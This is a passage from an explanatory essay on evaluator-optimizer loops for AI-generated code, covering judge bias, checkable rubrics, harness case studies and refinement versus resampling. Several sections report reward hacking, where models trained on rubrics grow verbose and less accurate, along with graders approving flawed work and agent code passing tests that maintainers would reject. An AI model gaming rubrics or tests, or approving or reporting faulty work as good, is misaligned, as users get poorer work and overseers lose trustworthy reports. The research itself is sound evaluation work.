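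The same gap appears when AI agents set out to improve one named quality. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, examined 403 changes to Python code that agents had described with words such as "readability" or "clarity". They compared the code before and after each change:

- The number of lines rose in 71.5% of cases.
- Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code, rose in 42.7% and fell in just 9.7%.
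- The Maintainability Index, a formula that combines length, complexity and other counts, fell in 56.1%.

Simplifying the logic was the most common aim in a sample of 231 changes, at 42.4%, so the small share of changes that lowered complexity is a poor result.

The other two figures are harder to interpret. Breaking a dense expression into several named steps adds lines and can lower the Maintainability Index, even if most people find the result easier to read. The median change in the index was −0.12 and the mean was −3.25, so a minority of large drops account for most of the decline. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may miss clarity of intent, and that some of the changes did more than improve readability. These figures therefore don't show that the agents made the code less readable. But a loop that used the index as its evaluator would have rejected many changes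 that an agent had labelled as improvements.

### When only the description changes

A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave model judges pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and added notes about the programs without changing the code. One note described the first program as a refined revision and the second as the original draft.

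On code generation tasks, the label "refined" influenced the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B much more than the code's correctness did. The model chose the program labeled "refined" 87% of the time when it was correct and 83% of the time when it was wrong. Without the label, it chose the first program 61% of the time when that program was correct and 56% of the time when it was wrong.

Length didn't always help. Attaching a long note justifying the first program made the same judge less likely to choose it. The results also varied between models and tasks, so a developer can't correct for them with one general rule.

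Larger judges were affected too. A GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between sets of tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the notes included irrelevant remarks about presentation. The "refined" label is the most relevant one for evaluator-optimizer loops, because every draft after the first is a revision. An evaluator that knows this might score a draft higher just because it was revised.

### Explicit requirements are easier

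Model judges do considerably better when the requirement is explicit. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, that AI agents must build and submit. Tests check whether each program works, and a model reviews whether the submission follows the project's written rules, such as leaving protected files alone. The model's decisions about rule violations matched the majority view of several human reviewers 85.2% of the time.

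Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Lu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a standard correction:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The judge's kappa was 0.710, which is usually considered substantial agreement. Solving for *p*ₑ gives about 49%, so the judge couldn't have scored this well by giving the same answer every time.

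In the same comparison, the model's readability scores correlated strongly with the human ones, which seems to favour vaguer grades too. This is evidence for the judges, but correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that rated every program one grade too high would correlate perfectly with the human reviewers, and in a loop it would pass GOOD work as EXCELLENT. The human scores were also averages over several people, which smooths out the individual tastes a user is likely to have.

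### People disagree as well

It may be unfair to expect more consistency from a model than from human reviewers, who also disagree. In Mittal and colleagues' edits, other people matched the developer's choice in only 20 of 30 cases. The ten developers in Szych and Schwerk's survey were sharply divided on whether DeepSeek's program was over-engineered. If "excellent" means whatever the user would prefer, a competent human colleague would also get it wrong fairly often.

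However, people agree much more when the question is narrower. Horikawa and colleagues had two people sort the sampled changes by which of eight readability problems they addressed, and the two agreed on 94.7% of the labels (kappa 0.80). *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.84 when two people assessed four separate dimensions of readability, and 0.79 when they looked for particular kinds of problem. The human judges in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), who worked from written guidelines, also reached quite high agreement on three quality attributes.

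The two readability studies probably overstate how well strangers would agree, because the raters in both were among the researchers who ran them. The studies also measured agreement about which features the code had, and two people can agree on those but disagree on how much they matter.

The short connection pool is an example of this. Competent reviewers would agree that a thread can wait indefinitely for a connection, and a good model would spot it too. Whether that makes the class FAIR or leaves it EXCELLENT depends on what the user plans to run. A human reviewer can ask the user, but the evaluator in fast-agent's example can't, so it has to guess those plans when it decides how the missing time limit affects the rating.

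## Turning a vague standard into criteria that can be checked

The evaluator has to guess what the user plans to run only because its prompt doesn't include those plans. The user, or a developer who knows the project, can replace "excellent" with criteria that settle the open questions in advance. How much this helps depends heavily on the wording of the criteria.

### Criteria that need evidence

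A criterion is checkable if the evaluator needs evidence to judge it, and another person could inspect that evidence in the work or in the result of running it. "The class handles errors well" is not checkable, because an evaluator can agree with it after a glance at the code. "If the server refuses two connections and accepts the third, the pool ends up with a working connection" is checkable, because the evaluator has to run the class, or at least trace the code and point to the lines involved.

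For a data file, the documentation for Anthropic's outcomes service contrasts a checkable criterion, that the price column contains numeric values, with a vague one, that the data "looks good". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, adds that a criterion should be worded so that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

A criterion can be checkable without being an executable test. For example, a careful reader can often tell whether a class ever resends a query. A criterion can also be very easy to check and still be bad. Requiring every method to have a comment of at least three lines would make most classes worse.

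For the connection pool, suppose the user runs a busy web service that records payments. The headings from fast-agent's code reviewer could then become something like this:

| Heading | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | When 20 threads share five connections, no two threads hold the same one at once | A test log of which thread holds each connection |
| Error handling | After the database restarts, the next borrower gets a working connection | A test with a stand-in server that drops every connection |
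| Error handling | If the server refuses two connections and accepts the third, the pool ends up with a working connection | The stand-in server's count of attempts |
| Error handling | The pool never sends a query twice | The stand-in server's count of queries |
| Performance | When all connections are in use, a borrower gets an error within a set time limit | The measured wait |
| Documentation | The documentation names the errors that trigger a retry | The sentence itself |

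Most of these rows specify something the request left open. For instance, the ban on sending a query twice would have stopped the loop in the invented example from accepting the draft that risked charging customers twice.

The short class from the previous section meets three of the six criteria, provided the database library raises the right error. It fails the criteria on restarts, the time limit and documentation, so the generator would get three precise complaints. For the nightly script, the developer could delete the rows on restarts and the time limit. The class would then need only one more sentence of documentation, and anyone reading the criteria could see why the verdict had changed.

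### Trying out the criteria first

Criteria can have bugs too. Microsoft (2026) warns developers about criteria that only check whether a name appears in generated code. A pool could accept a `timeout` argument but ignore it, and it would still pass such a check. Microsoft recommends building and running the project, and allowing a third verdict, "skipped", for criteria that don't apply. For example, if a version of the pool keeps no log, an evaluator can't sensibly pass or fail it on how it closes the log.

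A passing test is weak evidence that a change works if the test also passes without the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents had written and projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code. A developer can check a retry test by removing the retries from a copy of the pool and confirming that the test fails.

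A test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, about flaws in coding benchmarks, points out that tests written to confirm one particular change may reject other correct solutions. A test that looked for an attribute called `_idle` would fail a correct pool that used another name. Anthropic's guide suggests writing a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every check, which shows that the criteria can all be met at once. It also recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader will check.

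*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary digital tasks, shows how much work it takes to write thorough criteria. At least three people agree on the criteria for each task, including things a user would expect without asking, such as advice on cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. They decide whether to assess each criterion with a direct test, a check against cited web pages or a graded rubric. Then they try the criteria on good and bad sample answers, and revise them until valid alternatives pass and known failures lose marks.

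Few people would do all that for one Python class, but it makes more sense for a team that will reuse the criteria. As a shortcut, Anthropic suggests giving Claude a good example of the finished product, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into a rubric. A team with a connection pool it trusts could use that as the example, though it would have to remove criteria that only describe how that pool happens to work.

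### Four criteria for a web page

Visual design has fewer facts of this kind to test. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of using a generator and an evaluator for it anyway. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, started from the observation that Claude, left alone, tends to produce safe and predictable web pages. (A harness is the program around a model that runs its calls and tools.) "Is this design beautiful?" seemed too hard to answer consistently, so Rajasekaran replaced it with four criteria:

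- **Design quality:** colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- **Originality:** the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults. Purple gradients over white cards, a common sign of AI design, fail.
- **Craft:** spacing, contrast and the hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

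The first two criteria had more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The weights reflected the model's weaknesses as well as the designer's priorities, so a different model might need different weights.

These criteria are only partly checkable. An evaluator can point to a purple gradient, but whether a design has "a distinct mood" is largely a matter of opinion. Rajasekaran made the grading less subjective by giving the evaluator sample designs with detailed scores. The samples provided reference points that a bare rating lacks, brought the evaluator's grades closer to Rajasekaran's preferences, and reduced drift between iterations. The evaluator also controlled a web browser, so it could click through the live page and take screenshots before grading.

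Each design went through 5 to 15 iterations, and a full run could take four hours. After each evaluation, the generator decided whether to refine its design or try a completely different one. For a Dutch art museum, it had produced a polished dark page by the ninth iteration. On the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between rooms.

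Scores generally rose and then levelled off, and the later designs tended to be better. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

The generator also received the criteria, so their wording affected its pages directly. A phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look. Even the first drafts, written before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions and needed only a single call. Comparing the loop's result with one draft from a generator given the same criteria would show whether the extra calls are worthwhile.

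### Contracts for a whole application

Rajasekaran then used the arrangement to build complete applications. A third agent, the planner, expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoided detailed technical decisions because a mistake in them would carry through to all the later work.

The generator worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Before writing code for a sprint, it proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. In a project to build a program for making video games, the contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

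One criterion in the project was that dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with the chosen tile. The evaluator tried this in the running program and found that tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended. Another criterion was that other software could reorder an animation's frames by sending the program a request. The server read the word "reorder" in the request's address as a frame number and returned an error. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) mention that the unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, had missed this kind of fault.

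A contract would require a testable definition of "automatic retry logic" before anyone wrote the pool. However, both parties to the contract are models, and neither has information about what the user's queries do, so the contract could contain 27 precise criteria for the wrong pool.

The evaluator also graded each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion had a hard threshold, and a grade below any one of them failed the sprint regardless of the other grades. With thresholds like these, a connection pool that loses its connections whenever the database restarts would fail even if its code were very readable.

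Rajasekaran compared the full system with a single agent on the game-making program, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. The full system took six hours and cost $200. Its game was playable, although Rajasekaran got stuck at a wall too high to jump over.

The comparison can't separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's or from the effect of spending more. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best program. The planner also expanded the request into 16 features, so the two systems weren't building to the same specification.

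### Teaching the evaluator to reject work

In early runs, the evaluator wasn't much use. Rajasekaran saw it find real faults, then dismiss them as minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts a human would have disagreed with, and rewrote the prompt to address them. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

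Checkable criteria reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. An evaluator that can decide which faults matter may reach the wrong verdict even when it has the evidence. For the connection pool, the developer could add a rule that a criterion fails if any of its tests fails, however minor the failure looks.

With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of each build. The generator could now handle many tasks that had previously needed checking, and on those the evaluator only added overhead. The evaluator still helped with harder tasks. When the system built a browser-based music studio, for example, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button changed its appearance but captured no sound.

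Building the music studio took just under four hours and cost $124.70. Of that, the three evaluations cost $10.39, and the two rebuilds prompted by the first two evaluations cost $42.77. A developer can therefore save more by avoiding needless revisions than by choosing a cheaper evaluator.

Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened to the results thought the program was well developed but the music was poor. The evaluator could operate the studio's controls but couldn't hear the music, so it lacked the evidence to apply a criterion like "the melody is pleasant", however it was worded.

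All of this comes from one engineer's case reports on a few projects, and the engineer works for the company that sells the model. Rajasekaran wrote the criteria, tuned the evaluator towards a personal standard and then judged the results, with no blind comparison by anyone else. The reports are quite convincing about how an evaluator goes wrong, since Rajasekaran could see the faults and the approvals in the logs, but they are much weaker evidence of how far the loop improves a product. Prabaker told the audience that the scores help to track progress on one product but are not very comparable between products.

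### A brief on fast charging

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's service, gives a smaller example in which readers can follow every verdict. An agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States. The agent could cite up to six sources, each with an exact quotation. The grader used the same model with a fresh context and could open the cited pages itself.

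The task listed seven topics in a few words each, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each one. For "demand charges", which are fees based on a customer's peak use of electricity, the brief had to give a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. For "named-operator economics", it had to give a charging company's net profit or loss and cite the company's annual or quarterly report to the US financial regulator, rather than a press release or news article.

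The first draft failed both criteria. It gave no figure for demand charges and cited a news site for the losses of a company called EVgo. The second draft added a charge of $20 per kilowatt and cited a document on the regulator's website. The grader rejected this draft too, because the document was a press release that EVgo had filed there. The third draft cited the annual report, and the grader passed it. The run took just under 13 minutes.

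The second and third drafts both give the 2024 loss as $126.7 million, so the last revision seems to have improved only the sourcing. An annual report is a better authority than a press release, but the second draft would have been enough for a reader who just wanted the number.

The accepted draft doesn't fully meet the rubric either. The criterion called for the operator's most recent annual or quarterly report. The draft used the report for 2024, although the run took place in May 2026 and listed American companies report every quarter. The quotation beside each source was also supposed to support the claim, but the one for EVgo's loss is a table heading that doesn't include the loss. The example was chosen to show how well the method works, yet the grader passed the draft on both points.

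The EVgo criterion had several parts, and the grader seems to have overlooked one, which is a common mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 53,447 cases in which a model gave credit for a criterion and three stronger models all refused it. In the largest group, 32.9% of the cases, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. A developer can make this mistake less likely by giving each requirement its own line.

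### Writing for a grader that wants to say yes

Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader's default failure is to approve everything. If the rubric only requires it to check that the brief covers demand charges, it can pass the brief after finding a paragraph on the subject, without opening a source. They say most first drafts pass this way, so the loop never runs. They recommend making the grader produce evidence, such as a page it has fetched or a line number in a file, before it can pass anything.

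They also argue that it is better to be too strict than too lenient, because strictness adds an extra round, while leniency ends the loop with the fault still in place. This is true as long as the generator can meet the criterion. Nowicki and Bhat treat a complaint that recurs round after round as a sign that it can't.

Several of their other suggestions would carry over to the connection pool:

- Describe what counts as proof instead of prescribing a command. If the command isn't installed, the check may silently never happen.
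- Rule out likely shortcuts. The charging rubric forbade replacing a dead page with a copy found elsewhere. A rubric for the pool could forbid tests that replace the pool's own retry code with a dummy.
- Fix the form of the feedback, with one line for each failure and what to do about it.
- List what the grader should ignore, such as matters of style and features nobody requested.

The last of these might have let the first draft pass in Anthropic's stack example.

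### Can an evaluator grade taste?

Anthropic's published advice on subjective work is inconsistent. On 5 March 2026, Anthropic warned against criteria too subjective to apply consistently. Rajasekaran's account of grading web pages for mood and originality came out 19 days later. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) said that outcomes also work for subjective quality, such as whether text matches a brand's voice. One customer, the writing service Spiral, uses them to score drafts against its owner's editorial principles and the user's style, and returns only the drafts that pass. Nowicki and Bhat take a middle position, that grading subjective quality works if the rubric "pins down the bar".

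The texts are easier to reconcile if we read the March advice as mainly about consistency. Rajasekaran's criteria and scored samples replaced the question of whether something is beautiful with the question of whether it fits a particular person's taste. An evaluator may answer the second question fairly consistently even if it can't answer the first. A company that wants text in its brand's voice needs exactly this, because it decides what that voice is. But a user who asks for an "excellent" web page would get one judged by Rajasekaran's taste without having agreed to it.

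None of these texts provides data on whether the approach works for matters of taste. The May announcement reports gains on internal benchmarks, but it gives no separate figure for brand voice or design and no evidence that readers prefer the drafts Spiral accepts. The March warning also comes without data.

A developer can test a particular case without settling the general question. They can have two people who know the brand grade 20 drafts separately, and have the evaluator grade each draft twice. If the people disagree, the rubric probably needs more work. If they agree with each other but the evaluator disagrees with them, the March advice applies. It also applies if the evaluator often contradicts itself.

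### What the author didn't think of

A rubric covers only the qualities its author thought to write down. The generator revises the work to satisfy those criteria, so other qualities may get worse while the grade goes up.

Model training provides good evidence for this. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to raise its score on rubrics, mostly for medical and scientific questions. They then asked three leading models to compare its medical answers with those of the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

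The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. With code, too, "has type hints" and "keeps a log" come to mind at once, while "never sends a query twice" usually occurs only to someone who has seen a query sent twice.

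Part of the damage comes from adding up the points, because a model can miss the one important decision and earn the points back with easy advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also trained a model on medical rubrics. Its score on the usual kind of criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

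When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that all those in a group had to be met together, the model recovered about a third of the loss. This supports hard thresholds like Rajasekaran's. But even their best version, which also listed conditions that void a group, scored only 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, well below the untrained model.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a loop, because training runs for hundreds of steps, while a loop may revise one draft three times. The judges were also models. But automatic tests of code show a similar gap with no rubric training involved. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents had proposed to real software projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed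 296 changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. METR notes that the agents, which date from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

Having a model write the rubric doesn't solve the problem. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) is a benchmark of questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one of its cases, a confident false answer scored 64 points higher than an honest one under a generated rubric.

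Good work can also fail a rubric because the rubric's author didn't foresee it. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed the test as written.

The objection is largely right about a rubric that someone writes once and never revises. People often can't write a complete one in advance, however careful they are. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people needed criteria to grade model outputs, but also needed to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Their standards changed as they went, which the study calls criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people added criteria in the same way, and raises the question of whether they were learning what they wanted or just reacting to the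 outputs in front of them.

A developer can deal with both possibilities by revising the rubric between runs and trying each new criterion on drafts that didn't inspire it. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates a related step by attacking a rubric to find its defects before anyone uses it for training. For the connection pool, the developer might read the accepted class, notice that it writes the database password to its log, and add a criterion forbidding that. The developer could also ask someone to compare the accepted class with the first draft without looking at the rubric. If that person prefers the first draft, their reason is probably a missing criterion.

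## What feedback and further rounds do to the output

If that person prefers the first draft, the user has paid for several rounds that made the class worse. Whether further rounds help depends largely on what new information the generator gets between drafts.

Feedback is best defined by the information it adds to what the generator already had. For the short connection pool, "improve it" adds nothing, because the generator could have inferred that the user would like a better class. "A thread can wait indefinitely for a connection" adds a little, by pointing out a fault that the generator could have found in the code on its own.

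A failing test can give the generator much more information. Suppose a developer runs the pool with the project's real database library, and the first connection fails with an `OperationalError`. The class retries only after a `ConnectionError`, so it stops after one attempt. The generator couldn't have found this problem by rereading its code, because the request didn't include the library's name.

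A bare "this failed" gives no information about what to change, but it lets the program discard the draft and ask for another, which can be more useful than a page of comments.

### Twelve turns of "improve it"

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested what happens when the feedback adds almost nothing. It used 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks, covering scientific ideas, Python code for data analysis, and hard competition mathematics. Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each answered every task and then revised the answer 11 times.

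The vague instructions were "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". The specific ones called for more novelty or more practicality in ideas, more speed or more readability in code, and more detail or a different method in mathematics. Unit tests checked the code. A Gemini model compared the mathematical answers with the official ones and graded everything else.

In their summary, Javaji and colleagues say that gains in code arrive early, but for the two strongest coding models, Claude and GPT-OSS-20B, the pass rate was highest on the first turn, before any feedback. Claude passed 90% of the tasks on that turn in one set of runs. The rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth turn.

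Under the vague instructions, Claude's programs also grew to between 24 and 44 times the length of the first drafts by the twelfth turn. They still grew about 14-fold when the instruction was to make the code faster, and about tenfold when it was to make the code more readable.

In one run, the task was to label a chart and the instruction was "make it better". Because the instruction didn't say what counted as better, Llama optimized for speed and spent most of the run cutting tiny amounts of time from the labelling. The code passed its tests on 10 of the 12 turns, but its grade for pragmatism (how well the solution suits the size of the problem) dropped from 7 to 2 out of 10 after a single revision.

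Specific instructions did improve the quality they named, but other qualities sometimes got worse. When asked for an idea about ocean currents, Claude first proposed swarms of small sensors that would follow and map them. After two requests for something more novel and surprising, it proposed quantum-entangled organisms that could sense the past and future. By the twelfth turn, it was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The originality grade rose from 6 to 9, and the feasibility grade fell from 5 to 1.

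In mathematics, by contrast, success rates on the last turn reached 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama when the instruction was to explain each step in more detail, but were often below 20% when it was to try a different method. Llama's result is surprisingly good for a small model on problems this hard. Another model did the marking, so the result needs checking by exact comparison of the answers. Vague feedback could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. On one problem, Claude found the right answer on the third turn, kept it for four turns, and then returned to its original mistake for the rest of the run.

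This experiment isolates vague feedback, but it doesn't test an evaluator-optimizer loop. After the first turn, each prompt contained only the model's last answer and the instruction, without the task, so the model couldn't check whether its code still did what the user wanted. There was also no evaluator to stop a run when a draft worked. An evaluator with the same unit tests would have accepted most of Claude's first drafts. The protocol most resembles a loop whose evaluator rejects every draft without giving a reason.

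### Loops that grade the work

Results look better when something grades the drafts. CodeQUEST, a 2025 system that scores and rewrites code, has a reported mean improvement of 52.6%. But a loop revises drafts to raise its own evaluator's grade, so confirming that the code got better requires a scorer outside the loop.

*LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) did use an outside check. One agent, the Creator, wrote models of how materials such as rubber and brain tissue deform under load. Another, the Inspector, checked each proposal against nine named physical laws and sent it back if it broke one. A separate numerical test was then run on the finished models. When the Creator worked alone, 90% of the models written by Claude Opus 4.7 passed, compared with 47% of those written by Kimi K2.5. Adding the Inspector raised these shares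 to 95% and 60%.

These are real gains on checkable criteria, but they may not all come from revision. The Inspector also filters the output, since only models it approves leave the loop. The share of good models could therefore rise even if no rewrite improved a model.

The largest gains come from a setting where software can measure how good a draft is. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 contest problems, such as planning delivery routes, that have no known best answer. A model wrote a program, received its score on test cases, and revised it for four hours. The final result came from separate test cases, on a scale where the average human contestant gets 1,260. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 841 with little or no revision and 1,520 after four hours of revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 832 to 1,352.

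A score like this adds new information every time, because the model can't predict exactly how well a routing program will do. But the revisions raised the cost for o4-mini-high from about 4 cents per problem to $7.17, enough to pay for roughly 175 single attempts. With a reliable score, a script could have run all 175 and kept the best one.

Anthropic reports that its outcomes feature improved task success by up to 10 points over "a standard prompting loop", which is a tougher comparison than a single draft. It reports the largest gains on the hardest problems and, in internal tests of file generation, gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many calls or tokens either side used, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts.

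### The same budget spent on fresh drafts

A loop that writes four drafts has four chances to write a good one, so the feedback has helped only if the loop does better than independent drafts made with the same number of calls. fast-agent's default of three refinements takes up to eight calls. The same eight calls could produce eight independent drafts, with a test used to select one, or four independent drafts with one evaluation each.

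If each fresh draft passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* drafts passes is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each draft independently has a probability *p* = 0.4 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of eight drafts succeeds is about 98%. But if the generator makes the same mistake every time, *p* is zero and more drafts won't help. The pool that waits for the wrong error is an example. Fresh drafts work well when failures are random, while feedback is most likely to help when the generator lacks a fact.

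Two papers from 2023 made researchers take this comparison seriously. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 benefited from repairing its own code but that weaker models often didn't, as Arimbur recounts in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026). They also found that repair was often no better than drawing more samples. Huang and colleagues found that a model often did worse on reasoning tasks when they asked it to correct itself without telling it whether its answer was right. Many of the gains others had reported came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop.

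*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the test for mathematics with small Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It compared each method with asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, using the same number of generated tokens. Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than this vote, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse.

Self-Refine had little effect on accuracy. In five of the six settings, its accuracy after three rounds of criticism was the same as a single answer's, but it used about five or six times as many tokens. The vote scored between 3.6 and 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine, though some of these gaps could be due to chance.

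Voting works for math problems because many of the answers to the same problem are identical. Two implementations of a connection pool almost never match, so choosing among fresh drafts of code requires a test or an evaluator.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used tests. The models were small Qwen coding models, the tasks were 378 short Python problems, and each model could retry up to eight times after a failure. Only the material in the retry prompt varied:

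| Added to the original task | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test's actual output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the two smaller models, starting afresh worked best. Information has to be usable as well as new. In the third row, the test output gave the failing input, the expected value and the actual one, yet Verma detected no benefit over the bare notice.

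The smallest model solved 56.6% of the problems on its first try, so the loop with test output appears to gain 12.2 points, but it still finished 6.1 points behind plain retries. In every row, the program used the tests to decide when to stop, so the tests themselves contributed a lot to the results.

Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, where a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The penalty was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, presumably because a good draft does less harm as an anchor. Verma found the same pattern in a second family of models, but the trend is based on only six configurations, and all of these models are far weaker than the ones that write most code now.

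The starting point can matter in larger projects too. A loop that keeps refining its first design may never reach a better one. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, an optimizer revised programs for two data-science competitions. Its best result came from starting with several separate functions in one competition and with a single function in the other.

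Arimbur's own experiments found more benefit from repair. Seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could make up to four repairs after seeing an error message. All of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one set of problems and by 16 to 30 on another. They fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of cases where the code ran and gave the wrong answer. Undefined names are easy to fix because the error message identifies them.

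Arimbur also compared repair with drawing five fresh samples on four of the models. Repair did worse on the smallest model, equally well on another and better on the other two. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, repair solved 93.3% of the problems using 112,000 tokens, while fresh sampling solved 90.9% using 231,000.

The saving in tokens is misleading because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling always drew all five samples. Each sample used about 280 tokens, and the model solved 83% of the problems on its first attempt. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed at most about 78,000 tokens, assuming a similar success rate. The fresh samples also used randomness in the choice of words, while the repairs did not. The higher pass rates are still a sign that stronger models make better use of error messages.

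The same experiments include an example of missing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 competitive programming problems on its first attempt, partly because the programs had to read input and print output in a particular way. After repairs, it solved eight. Fresh samples from the same prompt might well have repeated the formatting mistake.

A loop can also beat choosing the best of several attempts when both methods have the same budget. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a model wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train another program to play simple games with keys and doors. One method revised a reward function after a diagnosis of the training run, while the other wrote three and kept the best. Revision scored 97.6% to 92.3% on one game and 86.7% to 60.1% on a second, and the methods tied on a third. A diagnosis of a training run contains many facts that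 the model couldn't have known when it wrote the first version.

*SPLICE* (2026), which searches for better prompts, suggests measuring how often a revision improves the work before starting a long run. With small models, 21% of edits helped, so by the formula above, three tries had about an even chance of at least one improving the work. On hard science questions, two iterative methods and simply choosing among ten samples all scored between 62.9% and 64.6%, averaged over six models, and the differences were within the noise.

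### When quality has no test

These experiments mostly measure whether an answer is correct. Someone who asks for excellent code also cares about readability, security and speed, and the equal-budget evidence on those qualities is quite discouraging for loops.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of generated code. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam then ran ten techniques on four models, with budgets of four, eight or sixteen calls, and compared them with best-of-n, which writes several independent drafts and keeps the one ranked highest. The ranking was based mainly on a static analyzer, a program that looks for faults without running the code.

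Best-of-n matched or beat self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent in 13 to 16 of every 16 comparisons on measures that its ranking didn't optimize, including code complexity, the opinions of two model judges, and two security benchmarks. Much of the loops' improvement over a single draft therefore came from making more model calls.

Giving the loop a static analyzer's report can reduce the number of warnings while making the code worse by other measures. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) describes a system that marks the analyzer's warnings in the code, asks a model to fix them, and accepts a revision only if it is an improvement. It reduced the amount of insecure code by up to 32%. Kadam's analyzer loop also left fewer warnings than best-of-n, but a model judge rated its code lower for every model. On one set of problems, the loop's pass rate was up to 9.94 points below that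 of a single draft, even though the loop ran some of the tests along the way. That loss may be specific to an old and probably familiar benchmark, because no technique clearly changed correctness on newer contest problems.

In a final comparison, Kadam tried 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. On the quality each was designed to improve, 51 did better than a single draft. Compared with best-of-n, only one was clearly better and 22 were clearly worse. With 66 attempts, chance alone would produce about one such success.

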